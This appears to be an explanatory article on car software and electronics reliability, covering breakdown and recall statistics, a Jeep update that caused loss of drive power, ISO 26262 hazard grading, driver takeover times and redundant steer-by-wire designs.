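The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia required more proof in *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co* (2018), a case about Ford's electronic throttles in which the owners sought money for defective cars, not for injuries. The owners' experts, including Koopman, listed ways the throttle could fail, from corroded connectors to software bugs. None of them could say that such a fault had caused an incident in any owner's car, and the main technical experts had not inspected the cars. Ford's expert had examined ten of the cars and found nothing abnormal. The court rejected the warranty claims for lack of a causal link.

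The rulings differ partly for legal reasons, but the second also reflects a sensible rule about evidence. Experts are responsible for missing proof if the cars were available and nobody examined them, but when a car could not record the evidence, the manufacturer's design is part of the reason nobody can find it.

A brake override, which closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes, can provide some protection even when the cause of the acceleration is unknown. NASA observed that it gives a broad defence against mechanical, electronic and software failures, and NHTSA said it would consider requiring one. The trial evidence suggests that the override should not depend on the same software task that controls the throttle, because one failure could then disable both.

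## Do cars with more software fail more often, or only differently?

Cars with more software mostly fail differently rather than more often. In Germany, a ten-year-old car breaks down about half as often as one of that age did ten years ago, although it contains more electronics. American owners report more problems than they did a few years ago, but many of these concern phones and screens. Software has also caused some dangerous failures, such as a remote update that made hybrid Jeeps lose power on the road. However, electronics appear to prevent more crashes than vehicle failures of all kinds cause.

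### Breakdowns in Germany

*Pannenstatistik 2019* (2019), from Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, compares the causes of the breakdowns that the club's patrols attended in 1998 and 2018. The categories changed slightly between the two years, but the main shift is clear.

| Part of the car | Share of breakdowns, 1998 | Share of breakdowns, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and other electrics | 31.3% | 52.1% |
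| Engine, fuel injection and ignition | 32.5% | 19.0% |
| Cooling | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Wheels and tyres | 6.8% | 7.0% |

The starter battery alone accounted for 42.0 points of the 52.1 percent electrical share in 2018. The alternator, starter motor, lights and wiring together made up only 10.1 points, so the figures are weak evidence of a shift from mechanical wear to electronics. The electrical share can also rise without electrical faults becoming more common, if mechanical parts improve. Timing belts, for example, caused 56,866 breakdowns in 1998 and 9,993 in 2018.

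Electronics are partly to blame for the flat batteries. ADAC found that battery breakdowns were increasing every year because cars had many more electrical devices, including ECUs that keep drawing current for a while after the driver switches off. The breakdown rate also varied widely between brands. Across three years of registration, Minis averaged 2.1 battery breakdowns per 1,000 cars and Hondas 27.2. That difference makes it hard to believe some manufacturers' claim to ADAC that flat batteries were the owners' fault. Electronics can also prevent these breakdowns. BMW, which owns Mini, fits its cars with a system that monitors the battery's charge and switches devices off if it gets too low.

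Checking whether cars fail more often requires breakdown rates. ADAC calculates the number of breakdowns per 1,000 registered cars for each model and age. It sets one limit for the best 15 percent of models and another for the worst 5 percent. The table compares the limits for 2018 with those for 2024, which come from ADAC's *Pannenstatistik 2025* (2025).

| Age of car | Best 15% of models, 2018 | Best 15%, 2024 | Worst 5% of models, 2018 | Worst 5%, 2024 |
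|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 or fewer | 1.2 or fewer | Over 14.4 | Over 15.8 |
| 5 years | 5.1 or fewer | 3.0 or fewer | Over 26.3 | Over 30.8 |
| 7 years | 11.4 or fewer | 6.8 or fewer | Over 40.7 | Over 27.9 |
| 10 years | 21.3 or fewer | 10.7 or fewer | Over 65.3 | Over 28.1 |

The best models improved at every age, and so did the worst of the older cars. Only the worst of the younger models declined slightly. Several of these were made by Toyota, which has a reputation for reliability. Toyota told ADAC that the cars' starter batteries could not take in enough charge.

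Later figures are consistent with this. According to Auto24's *Toyota* (2026), ADAC puts the breakdown risk of a ten-year-old car at 3.1 percent, down from 6.5 percent ten years earlier. Stein (2026), in *ADAC-Pannenstatistik 2026*, attributes the improvement to sturdier parts and more consistent production. The total number of callouts is nevertheless rising, because Germans are keeping their cars longer and old cars break down more often.

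These statistics miss some failures in newer cars, because many of those cars come with the manufacturer's own breakdown service and ADAC is never called. A driver whose steering goes heavy and recovers after a restart is also unlikely to call a patrol, so the share of breakdowns caused by steering, only 0.3 percent in 2018, is a poor measure of how often power assist fails intermittently.

### What owners complain about

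The market research company JD Power asks the original owners of three-year-old cars in the United States about 184 possible problems and reports the number per 100 vehicles. Its 2025 survey of 34,175 owners found 202 problems per 100 vehicles (JD Power, 2025). Its 2026 survey of 33,268 owners found 204, the most since the company redesigned the study in 2022 (JD Power, *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit*, 2026).

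Infotainment (the screen, sound system and phone connections) accounted for 56.7 of the 204 problems. Four phone-related complaints made up 24.2 of them, and the most common was trouble connecting through Android Auto or Apple CarPlay. The survey weights every problem equally, so a phone that won't pair counts as much as an engine that stops in traffic.

In the 2025 survey, JD Power attributed only 9 percent of all problems, or about 18 per 100 vehicles, to software defects. Android Auto and CarPlay accounted for 8.4 of these, Bluetooth for 4.6 and Wi-Fi for 2.4. That leaves roughly 3 problems per 100 vehicles for all other software, including whatever controls the engine, brakes and steering. Some of those 3 may be serious, but the survey provides little evidence that software makes cars generally unsafe.

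The company also attributed the poor result in 2025 to the parts shortages and staff changes that manufacturers faced after the pandemic, when they built these cars for the 2022 model year. Newly launched models had 241 problems per 100 vehicles, compared with 196 for models carried over from earlier years. New models often have new software, but they also have new mechanical parts and assembly procedures.

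For electric cars, the answer depends on whether one counts breakdowns or the problems owners report. Among German cars three to five years old, ADAC recorded 4.2 breakdowns per 1,000 electric cars and 10.4 per 1,000 cars with combustion engines. In the 2026 American survey, electric cars did worse, with 237 problems per 100 cars against 198 for petrol cars. The comparison is rough, because the two countries sell different models and electric cars in the German statistics probably cover fewer miles. But an electric car has no timing belt, fuel pump or exhaust to fail, which could explain fewer breakdowns, while its owner may still report many problems with the screen.

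The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale in the German figures for cars first registered in 2020. Faults in on-board electronics stopped 1.3 of every 1,000 electric cars and 0.9 of every 1,000 combustion cars. But engine trouble, tyres and flat batteries together stopped more combustion cars than electric ones, and that gap was several times larger than the gap in electronic faults.

### Why recalls are hard to count

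News reports often cite recalls as evidence that software is making cars worse. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports that Recall Masters, a company that helps dealers with recalls, counted 119 software recalls in 2025, covering 8.19 million vehicles. That is 18 percent of the 670 recalls Recall Masters counted, but 13 percent of the 891 vehicle recalls in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Software recalls covered about 28 percent of recalled vehicles on either count.

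NHTSA's annual report has no software category, so no official series shows whether software's share of recalls is growing. The agency does track how many recalled vehicles received at least part of their repair over the air.

| Year | Vehicle recalls | Vehicles recalled | Repaired at least partly over the air | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 987 | 28.9 million | 2.0 million | 7% |
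| 2022 | 932 | 31.0 million | 5.2 million | 17% |
| 2023 | 894 | 34.8 million | 2.7 million | 8% |
| 2024 | 950 | 29.4 million | 6.8 million | 23% |
| 2025 | 891 | 29.3 million | 4.4 million | 15% |

The last column varies sharply from year to year because a few companies dominate it. Tesla accounted for three quarters of the vehicles in 2024, and Ford for more than half in 2025. Under US law, the correction of a safety defect is a recall whether a dealer makes the repair or the car downloads it. A remote repair also doesn't prove that software caused the defect, as Tesla's overstressed steering circuits showed.

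Annual recalls in the United States rose from 562 in 2005 to 912 in 2018, but have stayed close to that level since. Auto-Medienportal reports a similar pattern in Germany, where recalls rose from 185 in 2010 to 532 in 2025, with most of the growth before 2018. The number of vehicles recalled in the United States peaked at about 50 million a year from 2014 to 2016, when faulty airbag inflators and ignition switches were among the main causes.

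Several other things distort the trend:

- **Size.** A recall can cover one car or more than a million. Just four recalls in 2025, three by Ford and one by Toyota, accounted for 17 percent of all the vehicles recalled that year.
- **Pressure from the regulator.** NHTSA says it influenced recalls of 14.8 million vehicles in 2025, up from 8.8 million in 2024. Stricter enforcement can raise the total without any change in the cars.
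- **One manufacturer.** Ford made up almost half of the recalled vehicles in 2025, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*.
- **More rules.** Recalls for breaking a federal safety standard rose from 90 in 2005 to 242 in 2025. Since 2018, for example, every new car in the United States has had to have a rear-view camera, so a blank image can now lead to a recall.
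- **Repeated repairs.** When a fix fails, the manufacturer files another recall. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* describes 27,816 Polestar 2 cars that went through three recalls for the same rear-view camera.

Rear-view cameras account for a large share of the vehicles recalled over software. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Software Recalls* (2025), an unofficial list compiled from various sources, contains 130 recalls up to late August 2025, covering 6.5 million vehicles. Judging by their titles, 25 of these recalls concern the rear-view image, and they cover 2.9 million vehicles. Another 12 mention a stall or a loss of drive power and cover about 600,000 vehicles. Four concern the steering and cover about 380,000 vehicles, nearly all of them Teslas.

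A missing camera image is a safety problem, especially if a child is behind the car, but the driver can still control the car. The list also includes 694,271 Fords with fuel injectors that could crack and leak. Software did not cause that defect, though it may have been part of the remedy.

Recalls therefore show that dangerous software faults exist and give some idea of how varied they are, but they are a poor measure of whether such faults are becoming more common per car or per mile.

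### When software cuts the drive

A driver who loses steering assist can still turn the wheel by muscle, but can't replace the power of a failed engine or motor. The danger of losing power depends on where it happens. A car that loses power at 110 km/h and slows by half a metre per second every second will roll for about a minute and cover more than 900 metres, which may be enough to reach the hard shoulder. If the failure happens while the car is pulling across a junction, it may stop in front of oncoming traffic.

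In January 2025 Honda recalled 294,612 vehicles because of a software error in the computer that controls fuel injection (recall 25V-031). CBT News' *Honda issues recall for nearly 295,000 vehicles amid engine stalling, power loss* explains that the faulty program could suddenly change how far the throttle was open, which might make the engine hesitate, lose power or stall. The recall covered the 2023 to 2025 Honda Pilot and the Type S versions of the Acura TLX and MDX. These models were also part of Honda's large steering recall in 2026.

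Honda began investigating in December 2023, and its supplier Denso reported a potential problem in April 2024. By mid-January 2025 Honda had 674 warranty claims, or 2.3 per 1,000 vehicles, and no reports of crashes or injuries. As with the Acura RDX, every recalled vehicle presumably had the faulty program, but most drivers either never encountered the conditions that triggered the fault or did not notice a brief hesitation.

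A second Honda recall, 25V-785, titled "Loss of Drive Power from Software Error", covers 256,603 vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V785* (2026) shows that Honda had dealt with 196,750 of them by July 2026, more than six months after it began notifying owners. About 53,000 still had the fault, not counting vehicles that had been scrapped, stolen or exported and those whose owners Honda could not reach.

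### An update that stopped hybrid Jeeps

The faults in Honda's recalls were errors in the cars' control software. In October 2025, some working Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids became dangerous after a remote update.

The update concerned the telematics module, the part that connects the car to the mobile network. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) describes what could follow:

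1. The car received the new software over the air.
2. The telematics module then failed to communicate completely with the hybrid control processor, which helps to manage the car's drive.
3. The incomplete communication could make the processor reset, in other words restart its program.
4. If the reset happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without any warning.

A module that has nothing to do with moving the car could therefore stop it. This weakens the distinction between annoying and dangerous software, because a fault in a connected feature is only an annoyance if the computers that drive, steer and brake the car can keep working despite it. The hybrid processor should arguably have treated a bad message from the telematics module as missing information and kept running.

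The fault came to light quickly. FCA US received its first reports on 10 October. Four days later, NHTSA telephoned to say it had more than 200 complaints and had seen owners discussing the problem online. FCA US decided on a recall on 16 October. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, all of which the company considered defective, and the company knew of no accidents or injuries.

Honda took almost five years after the first report to decide on its large steering recall. Worn connectors and rare software errors show up in one car at a time, over months or years, so each owner's problem may seem isolated. A bad update reaches thousands of cars within days, so the complaints arrive together and have an obvious common factor. That makes the cause easier to find, but many cars can fail before anyone can react.

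Releasing updates in stages reduces this risk. At the rate Jeep owners complained to NHTSA, a first batch of 1,000 cars would have produced about eight complaints. That should be enough for a manufacturer to stop the release, provided it watches for reports for several days before updating more cars.

FCA US prevented further power losses by changing a setting on its own servers, so owners did not have to visit a dealer for that step. In February 2026, four months after the recall, NHTSA still listed the permanent repair as unavailable.

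In the 2026 JD Power survey, 40 percent of owners said their car had received a software update in the past year. Of those owners, 27 percent thought the update had improved the car and 58 percent noticed no difference. JD Power also links over-the-air updates to 2.5 additional problems per 100 vehicles, though owners' answers cannot show whether the updates caused those problems or only came before them.

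### Crashes caused and crashes prevented

Few crashes seem to start with a vehicle failure. The usual American figure comes from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, investigators identified the "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They assigned this to a driver in about 94 percent of cases and to a vehicle in about 2 percent. Tyres and brakes accounted for more than half of the vehicle failures, while steering, suspension, transmission and engine together accounted for only 3 percent.

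The survey is almost 20 years old, and it was poorly suited to finding electronic faults because investigators identified vehicle failures mainly by looking at the car, which can reveal a burst tyre but not a voltage dip or a processor reset. British police recorded a similar share more recently, listing a vehicle defect as a contributory factor in roughly 2 percent of injury crashes in the late 2010s. But police at the roadside also have difficulty detecting electronic faults, so the true share could be higher in both countries.

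The benefits of electronics are easier to measure, because researchers can compare crash records for cars with and without a given system. Electronic stability control, for example, brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, estimated in 2010 that stability control reduced the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 49 percent and of a fatal crash with another vehicle by 20 percent.

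Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. The same institute found in 2017 that cars with this system and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. A larger study by carmakers and the US government found a reduction of 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023, so the technology appears to be improving.

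Rear-end collisions make up nearly 30 percent of the crashes that American police record. If every car had emergency braking that halved them, total crashes would fall by about 15 percent. Electronic faults could cause that many crashes only if the old survey found just one in seven of the crashes caused by vehicle failures, and if all those failures were electronic. That is very unlikely, even allowing for faults that leave no trace.

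These estimates also reflect many of the systems' own failures. If a bad sensor disabled emergency braking in some cars, the resulting collisions are already in the crash records and reduce the measured benefit. But the estimates leave out crashes in which a car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind, because researchers measured how often the equipped car hit the one in front.

Stability control and emergency braking also have an easier task than software that drives. They activate for a second or two when the driver is about to crash, and if they fail to activate, the driver is in much the same position as in an older car without them.

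## What changes when nobody is ready to take the wheel?

Switching off the steering motor in response to a fault is safe only if an attentive driver is there to turn the wheel, which is heavy without the motor. If the driver is distracted, asleep or absent, nobody steers, and on a fast bend the car can start to leave its lane in about a second and a half. US government researchers therefore give the unexpected loss of automated steering the strictest safety grade whenever they cannot assume an attentive driver. Software can respond to many faults faster than a surprised person, but only if the car has a second way to steer.

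### Surprised drivers in a slow turn

Even an attentive driver is a less reliable backup than the design of ordinary power steering implies. *Power Steering Assist Failures* (Harbluk, Burns and colleagues, 2014) reports the Transport Canada experiment that NHTSA cited in the Ford Escape case, in which drivers unexpectedly lost steering assist while turning right at a simulated traffic light at about 10 km/h. According to NHTSA, the vehicles ranged from compact cars to a large SUV, and the drivers were demographically mixed. A turn counted as safe only if the driver completed it without stopping or straying from the lane at all. In every vehicle, at least 40 percent of the drivers failed to meet this standard.

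When drivers knew the assist was off, they made no unsafe turns and drove as fast as they did with full assist. They were evidently strong enough to steer without it, so the unsafe turns came mainly from surprise.

NHTSA's *Electric Power Steering Study* describes a similar test with a 2007 Saturn Ion, a small saloon. Engineers cut the power to the steering just as each of 15 drivers entered a left turn, where traffic pylons represented waiting pedestrians or a parked car. Fourteen avoided the pylons, but most drivers slowed almost to a halt before continuing, and one stopped and did not go on. Transport Canada would have counted that stop as unsafe, so the results of the two tests are closer than the pylon count suggests.

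With power assist, turning the Ion's steering wheel took about 5 pounds of force at any speed. Without assist, it took 21 to 22 pounds at 5 mph and 49 pounds at a standstill. A driver who brakes almost to a stop therefore gains time but makes the steering heavier.

The Ion had a real fault of its own, which shows how such a surprise can arise. A safety check on the steering motor could shut off the assist only when the motor was drawing no current, as on a straight road or when the wheel passed through the centre between two turns. The driver therefore lost the assist when it wasn't needed, and might not notice until the next turn.

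There is little other published research. *Development of Evaluation Methods for Steering Loss of Assist* (2019) notes that few test protocols exist. *Sudden Loss of Steering Assist Simulation Methodology Development and Validation* (2026) describes a simulation that predicts a car's path, and the effort needed to correct it, when steering assist fails in a corner. The simulation deliberately leaves out differences between drivers, so it can show how heavy the steering gets but not how a surprised driver will respond.

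In both driver tests, people were already steering when the assist failed. Somebody who is only supervising the software starts from a worse position.

### How engineers grade a hazard

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 score each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. It measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault happens. Situations that make up more than 10 percent of driving time get E4.
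- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. It measures how well the people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time, and C3 means that the situation is difficult or impossible to control.

The three scores determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard sets out the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the manufacturer's normal quality management is enough.

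A higher grade requires more rigorous design and testing. The standard's target for random hardware faults at ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than at ASIL B.

The calculation accounts for the driver through controllability. A fault that could kill somebody (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) totals 8 and is graded B if almost any driver can handle it (C1). If nobody is there to handle it (C3), the same fault on the same road totals 10 and is graded D.

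The standard's guidance reserves C1 for situations that at least 99 percent of drivers can handle and C2 for those that at least 90 percent can. By that measure, losing the assist in Transport Canada's turn looks more like C3. But a car that runs wide at 10 km/h rarely injures anyone badly, so severity is S1. With the highest exposure rating, the total is again 8, or ASIL B.

### The same fault without a driver

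The Volpe Center, a research centre within the US Department of Transportation, graded steering faults in a series of studies for NHTSA. For ordinary electric power steering, Becker and colleagues rated unintended steering by the motor ASIL D and loss of assist ASIL B. They based the B rating on the assumption that manual steering still works and is good enough for the driver.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) graded, for each level of automation, software that steers the car continuously. They split Level 2, where the driver must supervise, into two cases. In one, the system's design keeps the driver engaged. In the other, the driver can start doing something else, which the researchers treated as foreseeable misuse.

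| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| The system stops unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between system and driver | B | D, if a human can take over at all |
| The system interferes with other systems, such as stability control | B | D |

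The grades in the left-hand column reflect the reasoning behind ordinary power steering, in which a motor that steers wrongly is worse than one that doesn't steer. In the right-hand column, both failures have the same grade, so engineers can no longer reduce the danger of wrong steering by switching the motor off.

These grades are judgements about a generic system, not measurements of crashes. The researchers considered 48 driving situations and gave each hazard its worst grade from any of them, as the standard requires. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on scoring controllability in a car that may have no steering wheel. For Levels 4 and 5 they chose C3, the most cautious score, and did not assume any other system would step in. The D therefore shows how much care the design needs, and a car with a good backup may still be quite safe.

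The grades also affect parts that the software's developers may not have designed. Lane-centring software usually steers through the car's ordinary power steering motor. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* that the grades for ordinary steering assumed an engaged driver. If the software has to keep working after a fault, the steering system does too, so adding excellent driving software to a steering system designed for a human isn't enough.

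### Why manual steering stops being a safe state

In an earlier paper on steering systems, Becker and colleagues explain why the usual response to a fault, an immediate return to manual steering, does not suit automated cars. At Levels 3 to 5, a human may not be ready to take over at once, so switching to manual could leave nobody steering. The same can happen at Level 2 if the driver has stopped paying attention.

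The available safe states therefore depend on who is ready to drive. In the lane-centring study, Becker and colleagues allow the system to switch off immediately only at Level 1, or at Level 2 with an engaged driver. At Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or at Level 3, it can switch off after adequate notice. At Levels 4 and 5, the car may have to pull over or stop. The researchers accept that stopping in a traffic lane is normally unsafe, but consider it better than losing the steering at full speed.

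The speed at which a steering fault is most dangerous also changes. Heavy steering troubles a human driver most at low speed, but when nobody is steering, the wheel's weight doesn't matter. The danger then grows with speed because the car travels further before anything can correct its path.

If driving software steered using a motor that stayed off until the next restart, as in the original Ford Escape design, a brief bad signal on a motorway could disable the steering for the rest of the journey. The car would need another way to steer to the roadside before it could safely stop and restart.

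### The driver who is supposed to be watching

A Level 2 driver is legally and practically the backup, but supervising is harder than it sounds. Brewer and colleagues cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological principle from 1908 that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Too much work causes stress and mistakes, while too little makes attention wander. Automation may reduce overload but leave the driver with too little to do.

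A driver who takes over suddenly may also know little about the fault. The software may have been compensating for a malfunction that pulls the car to one side, so the driver first feels the pull when the software stops steering. In the Escape, the steering wheel often shook before the assist failed, a warning that a driver whose hands were off the wheel could miss. Several lights on the instrument panel may come on at once, and the driver has to work out which functions have stopped while also steering in traffic.

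A system's design may affect how willing drivers are to intervene. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, but some others switch off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an online survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allow this shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to report that they would stay hands-free when the traffic or the road became unnerving.

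Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and people who buy different brands may differ in other ways. Still, the survey supports the Volpe researchers' decision to treat driver engagement as a design requirement. Telling drivers in the owner's manual to pay attention does not justify the lower grade.

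### A bend at 100 km/h

A calculation shows how little time there may be. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) around a bend with a radius of 800 metres. It is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, which leaves 0.9 metres on each side. The steering motor fails, nobody is holding the wheel, and the front wheels straighten. The car continues in a straight line while the road curves away.

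The distance it drifts from its proper path is approximately:

drift = (speed × time)² ÷ (2 × radius)

After 38 metres, the car has drifted 38² ÷ 1,600, or 0.9 metres, and its side reaches the lane marking. At 100 km/h this takes about 1.4 seconds. The drift grows with the square of the time, so it is a quarter of a metre after 0.7 seconds and 1.9 metres after 2 seconds.

The next table adds two typical British bends from Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. They treated the car as a single point and calculated when that point would reach the edge of the lane, so the side of a real car would get there sooner.

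| Bend | Speed | Side of the car reaches the marking | Middle of the car reaches the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural road, 500 m radius | 60 mph (97 km/h) | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| The example above, 800 m radius | 100 km/h | 1.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Motorway, 2,000 m radius | 70 mph (113 km/h) | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |

A real car would probably take slightly longer, because friction in the steering keeps the wheels from straightening instantly. If the wheels stuck at their current angle instead, the car would keep following the bend until the curve changed. On a straight road, it might drift very slowly. The calculation assumes the motor fails at a bad moment, but such moments occur on many journeys.

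Braking hard doesn't keep the car in its lane either. On a dry road, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second per second from the instant of the failure still reaches the lane marking after about 1.75 seconds. By then it has slowed to 56 km/h, and it stops about a metre over the marking. That is much better than leaving the road at 100 km/h, but on a two-way road the car may end up in front of oncoming traffic.

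### How long people take to respond

Earlier laboratory studies cited by Mole and colleagues found that drivers typically respond within about one to two seconds when automated steering fails without an alarm and the need to steer is obvious. On the 800-metre bend, that response could come just before the car reaches the marking or well after it has crossed it. Getting the car stable again can take considerably longer than the initial response.

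Starting to steer at 1.4 seconds would also be too late to stay in the lane, because the car is still moving outwards at that moment. If the driver then steers twice as sharply as the bend requires, the car drifts the same distance again before it stops moving outwards. The driver therefore has to start steering in less than one second to stay within the 0.9 metres.

Mole and colleagues tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds in a driving simulator. The automation steered round a tight bend at about 18 mph until the researchers introduced a steering error without warning. The participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle to take over. They left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials. The most abrupt error would have taken the car to the road edge in 2.23 seconds, and the fitted results imply that participants responded to it in about 1.1 seconds on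 average.

Drivers took over later when the error was gentler, but still had more time to spare. When they also had to listen for particular letters, they responded slightly later and made smaller steering corrections. For a failure that would take the car to the edge of its lane in 2 seconds, the researchers' model predicts that an undistracted driver leaves the lane 1.3 percent of the time and a driver with the listening task 4.4 percent.

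Conditions favoured the participants, who knew that failures were coming, experienced dozens of them, looked ahead and had no traffic to deal with. In other research, people who didn't expect to take over were about a second slower. When Mole and colleagues added a one-second delay to their model, it predicted that cars would leave the lane in more than 75 percent of failures on the two British bends. That prediction depends heavily on the assumed delay.

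The simulator's steering wheel also worked normally. After a power steering failure, the driver would have to cope with both an unexpected takeover and an unexpectedly heavy wheel. Neither kind of experiment measured the two together.

An alarm can help. In a study cited by Brewer and colleagues, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration warned them that they were leaving the lane. That might be quick enough on the example bend if the alarm sounded the moment the motor failed. But a driver who has begun to steer may not yet understand the situation. Other studies cited in the same report suggest that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their full attention to the road.

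### Ten seconds of notice

International rules already allow for this slower recovery. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system must keep driving, normally for at least 10 seconds after the request, before it starts to bring the car to a stop.

The car in the example would reach the lane marking in about a seventh of the ten-second notice period. At 100 km/h it would travel 278 metres in those ten seconds and, with its wheels straight, end up nearly 50 metres from its lane. The notice period therefore makes sense only if the steering still works while the driver gets ready.

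The regulation allows the car to begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, but as the braking calculation shows, a car on a bend still needs some form of steering while it slows down.

### Could software respond faster than a person?

Critics can fairly object that a human is a poor standard for comparison. A computer doesn't get bored or need to take hold of the steering wheel, and it can check a motor many times a second. If it detected the failure and a backup took over the steering within 0.1 seconds, the car on the example bend would drift about 5 millimetres. Even if it waited 0.2 seconds to be sure the fault was real, the drift would be only 2 centimetres. A driver who started steering after one second would already be almost half a metre off course.

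The objection is right for faults that the car detects, provided the car has a backup to switch to. A fast computer cannot turn the wheels if the only steering motor has failed. Becker and colleagues describe two solutions. One is a steering system that keeps working after any single electronic fault. The other is a second system that can turn the car, for example by braking the wheels on one side. Either way, the sensors, computers and power supply that steer the car after the fault must not depend on the part that failed, and the changeover must be quick enough to keep the car on course.

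A human still has one advantage over a second motor because they don't depend on the car's own checks. If the software follows the wrong road marking, every electronic part may be working normally, and a backup motor will carry out the same wrong command. The participants in Leeds noticed errors like this because they could see the car drifting. A driverless car needs another way to detect these errors, as well as another way to steer.

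## How can a car keep steering after an electronic fault?

A car can keep steering after an electronic fault if it has a second set of sensors, computers, motor windings and power supplies, or if it can turn by braking the wheels on one side. Two fully independent sets of this equipment would almost never fail on the same trip, but real ones are not fully independent. A shared battery, the same software error in both sets or an unnoticed fault in the backup can make a double failure a thousand times more likely.

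### Voting and self-checking

A steering channel contains everything that turns a steering request into movement of the front wheels: sensors, a computer, a power supply and a motor or part of one. If a car has two channels and one computer calculates a steering angle of 4 degrees while the other calculates 9, comparing them shows that something is wrong but not which computer to trust. Becker and colleagues consider two controllers sufficient for a fail-safe system, which can hand the steering back to the driver when the controllers disagree. To keep steering without a driver, the car has to work out which channel is faulty.

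Three channels can do this by voting, in a design that engineers call "triplex":

1. Each of three computers calculates the steering angle. Suppose the results are 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees.
2. The 9.0 is far from the other two results, so the system presumes that the third computer is faulty and blocks its commands.
3. The remaining two computers go on steering, and the car reports that it needs service.
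4. If those two later disagree, there is no majority left, and the car has to go to a safe state, for example by slowing to a stop.

A "dual fail-safe" design uses two channels that each check themselves. For example, each channel may have two processors that do the same calculation. If their results differ, that channel shuts itself off and the other keeps working alone. *Markov Chain-based Reliability Analysis for Automotive Fail-Operational Systems* (2017) assesses such a design for electric power steering and describes it as a promising way to get redundancy at a manageable cost. The design depends heavily on the self-checks. If a channel calculates a wrong angle and its own check misses the error, the two channels may push the wheels in different directions.

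Designers can mix the two approaches. Becker and colleagues sketch a system with three voting controllers and a dual fail-safe power supply. Hitachi (2022) describes a steer-by-wire prototype with two power sources and two sets of wiring, but three circuits in its steering-angle sensor. The reason is probably cost, since a third sensor circuit is small and can settle a disagreement between the other two, whereas a third power supply is heavy and expensive.

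### Turning the car with its brakes

A car can also change direction without using its steering. Braking only the left wheels slows that side of the car, which turns the car left. Stability control already brakes individual wheels, so most modern cars have the necessary hardware. That hardware could serve as the steering backup that Becker and colleagues suggest, so an automated car would not need a second steering motor.

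Turning a car with its brakes slows it at every correction and is less precise than steering, so the method is better suited to reaching the roadside than to finishing a journey. The brakes must also have power when the steering has none, so one blown fuse must not be able to disable both.

### Cars without a steering shaft

Steer-by-wire cars without a steering column need this kind of backup even when a human is driving, because the driver can't turn the wheels by muscle. The 2014 Infiniti Q50 avoided the problem by keeping a full steering column that a clutch could reconnect, according to MotorTrend's *Steering the 2027 Mercedes-Benz EQS With Steer-by-Wire*. The Tesla Cybertruck in North America and the Nio ET9 in China were the first of the current cars to leave the column out.

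Mercedes-Benz has developed a similar system for its EQS saloon, which it says has two signal paths from the steering wheel to the road wheels. If both fail, the car can still change direction by steering its rear wheels and braking individual wheels. MotorTrend reports that the EQS, like the Tesla and the Nio, has two power converters, two communication circuits and two separate sets of windings in each steering motor. A motor with two sets of windings can keep turning on one of them, though usually with less force. The EQS and the Nio also have a third set of steering-angle sensors, which acts as a tiebreaker.

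After a fault in either circuit, the EQS limits its speed to 54 mph and restricts how far it will drive. Mercedes chose a distance long enough to get the car out of Norway's 15.2-mile Lærdal Tunnel. The Cybertruck displays warnings but lets the driver carry on using the backup, with fewer restrictions.

The Japanese supplier JTEKT makes the steer-by-wire system in the Lexus RZ. *Outlook for Steering Technology in a Period of Major Changes in Mobility* (Naito, 2025) describes the company's J-EPICS design, which has one unit at the steering wheel and another at the front axle. Each unit has a main side and a sub side, each with its own microcontroller, motor drive and sensors. If a part on one side fails, the other side keeps the unit working.

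Duplication also creates more conditions to test. An ordinary duplicated power steering system has two sides that can each work or fail, which gives four possible combinations. A system with two of these units has 16 combinations, and the units have to change state together. Naito describes the resulting amount of testing as enormous.

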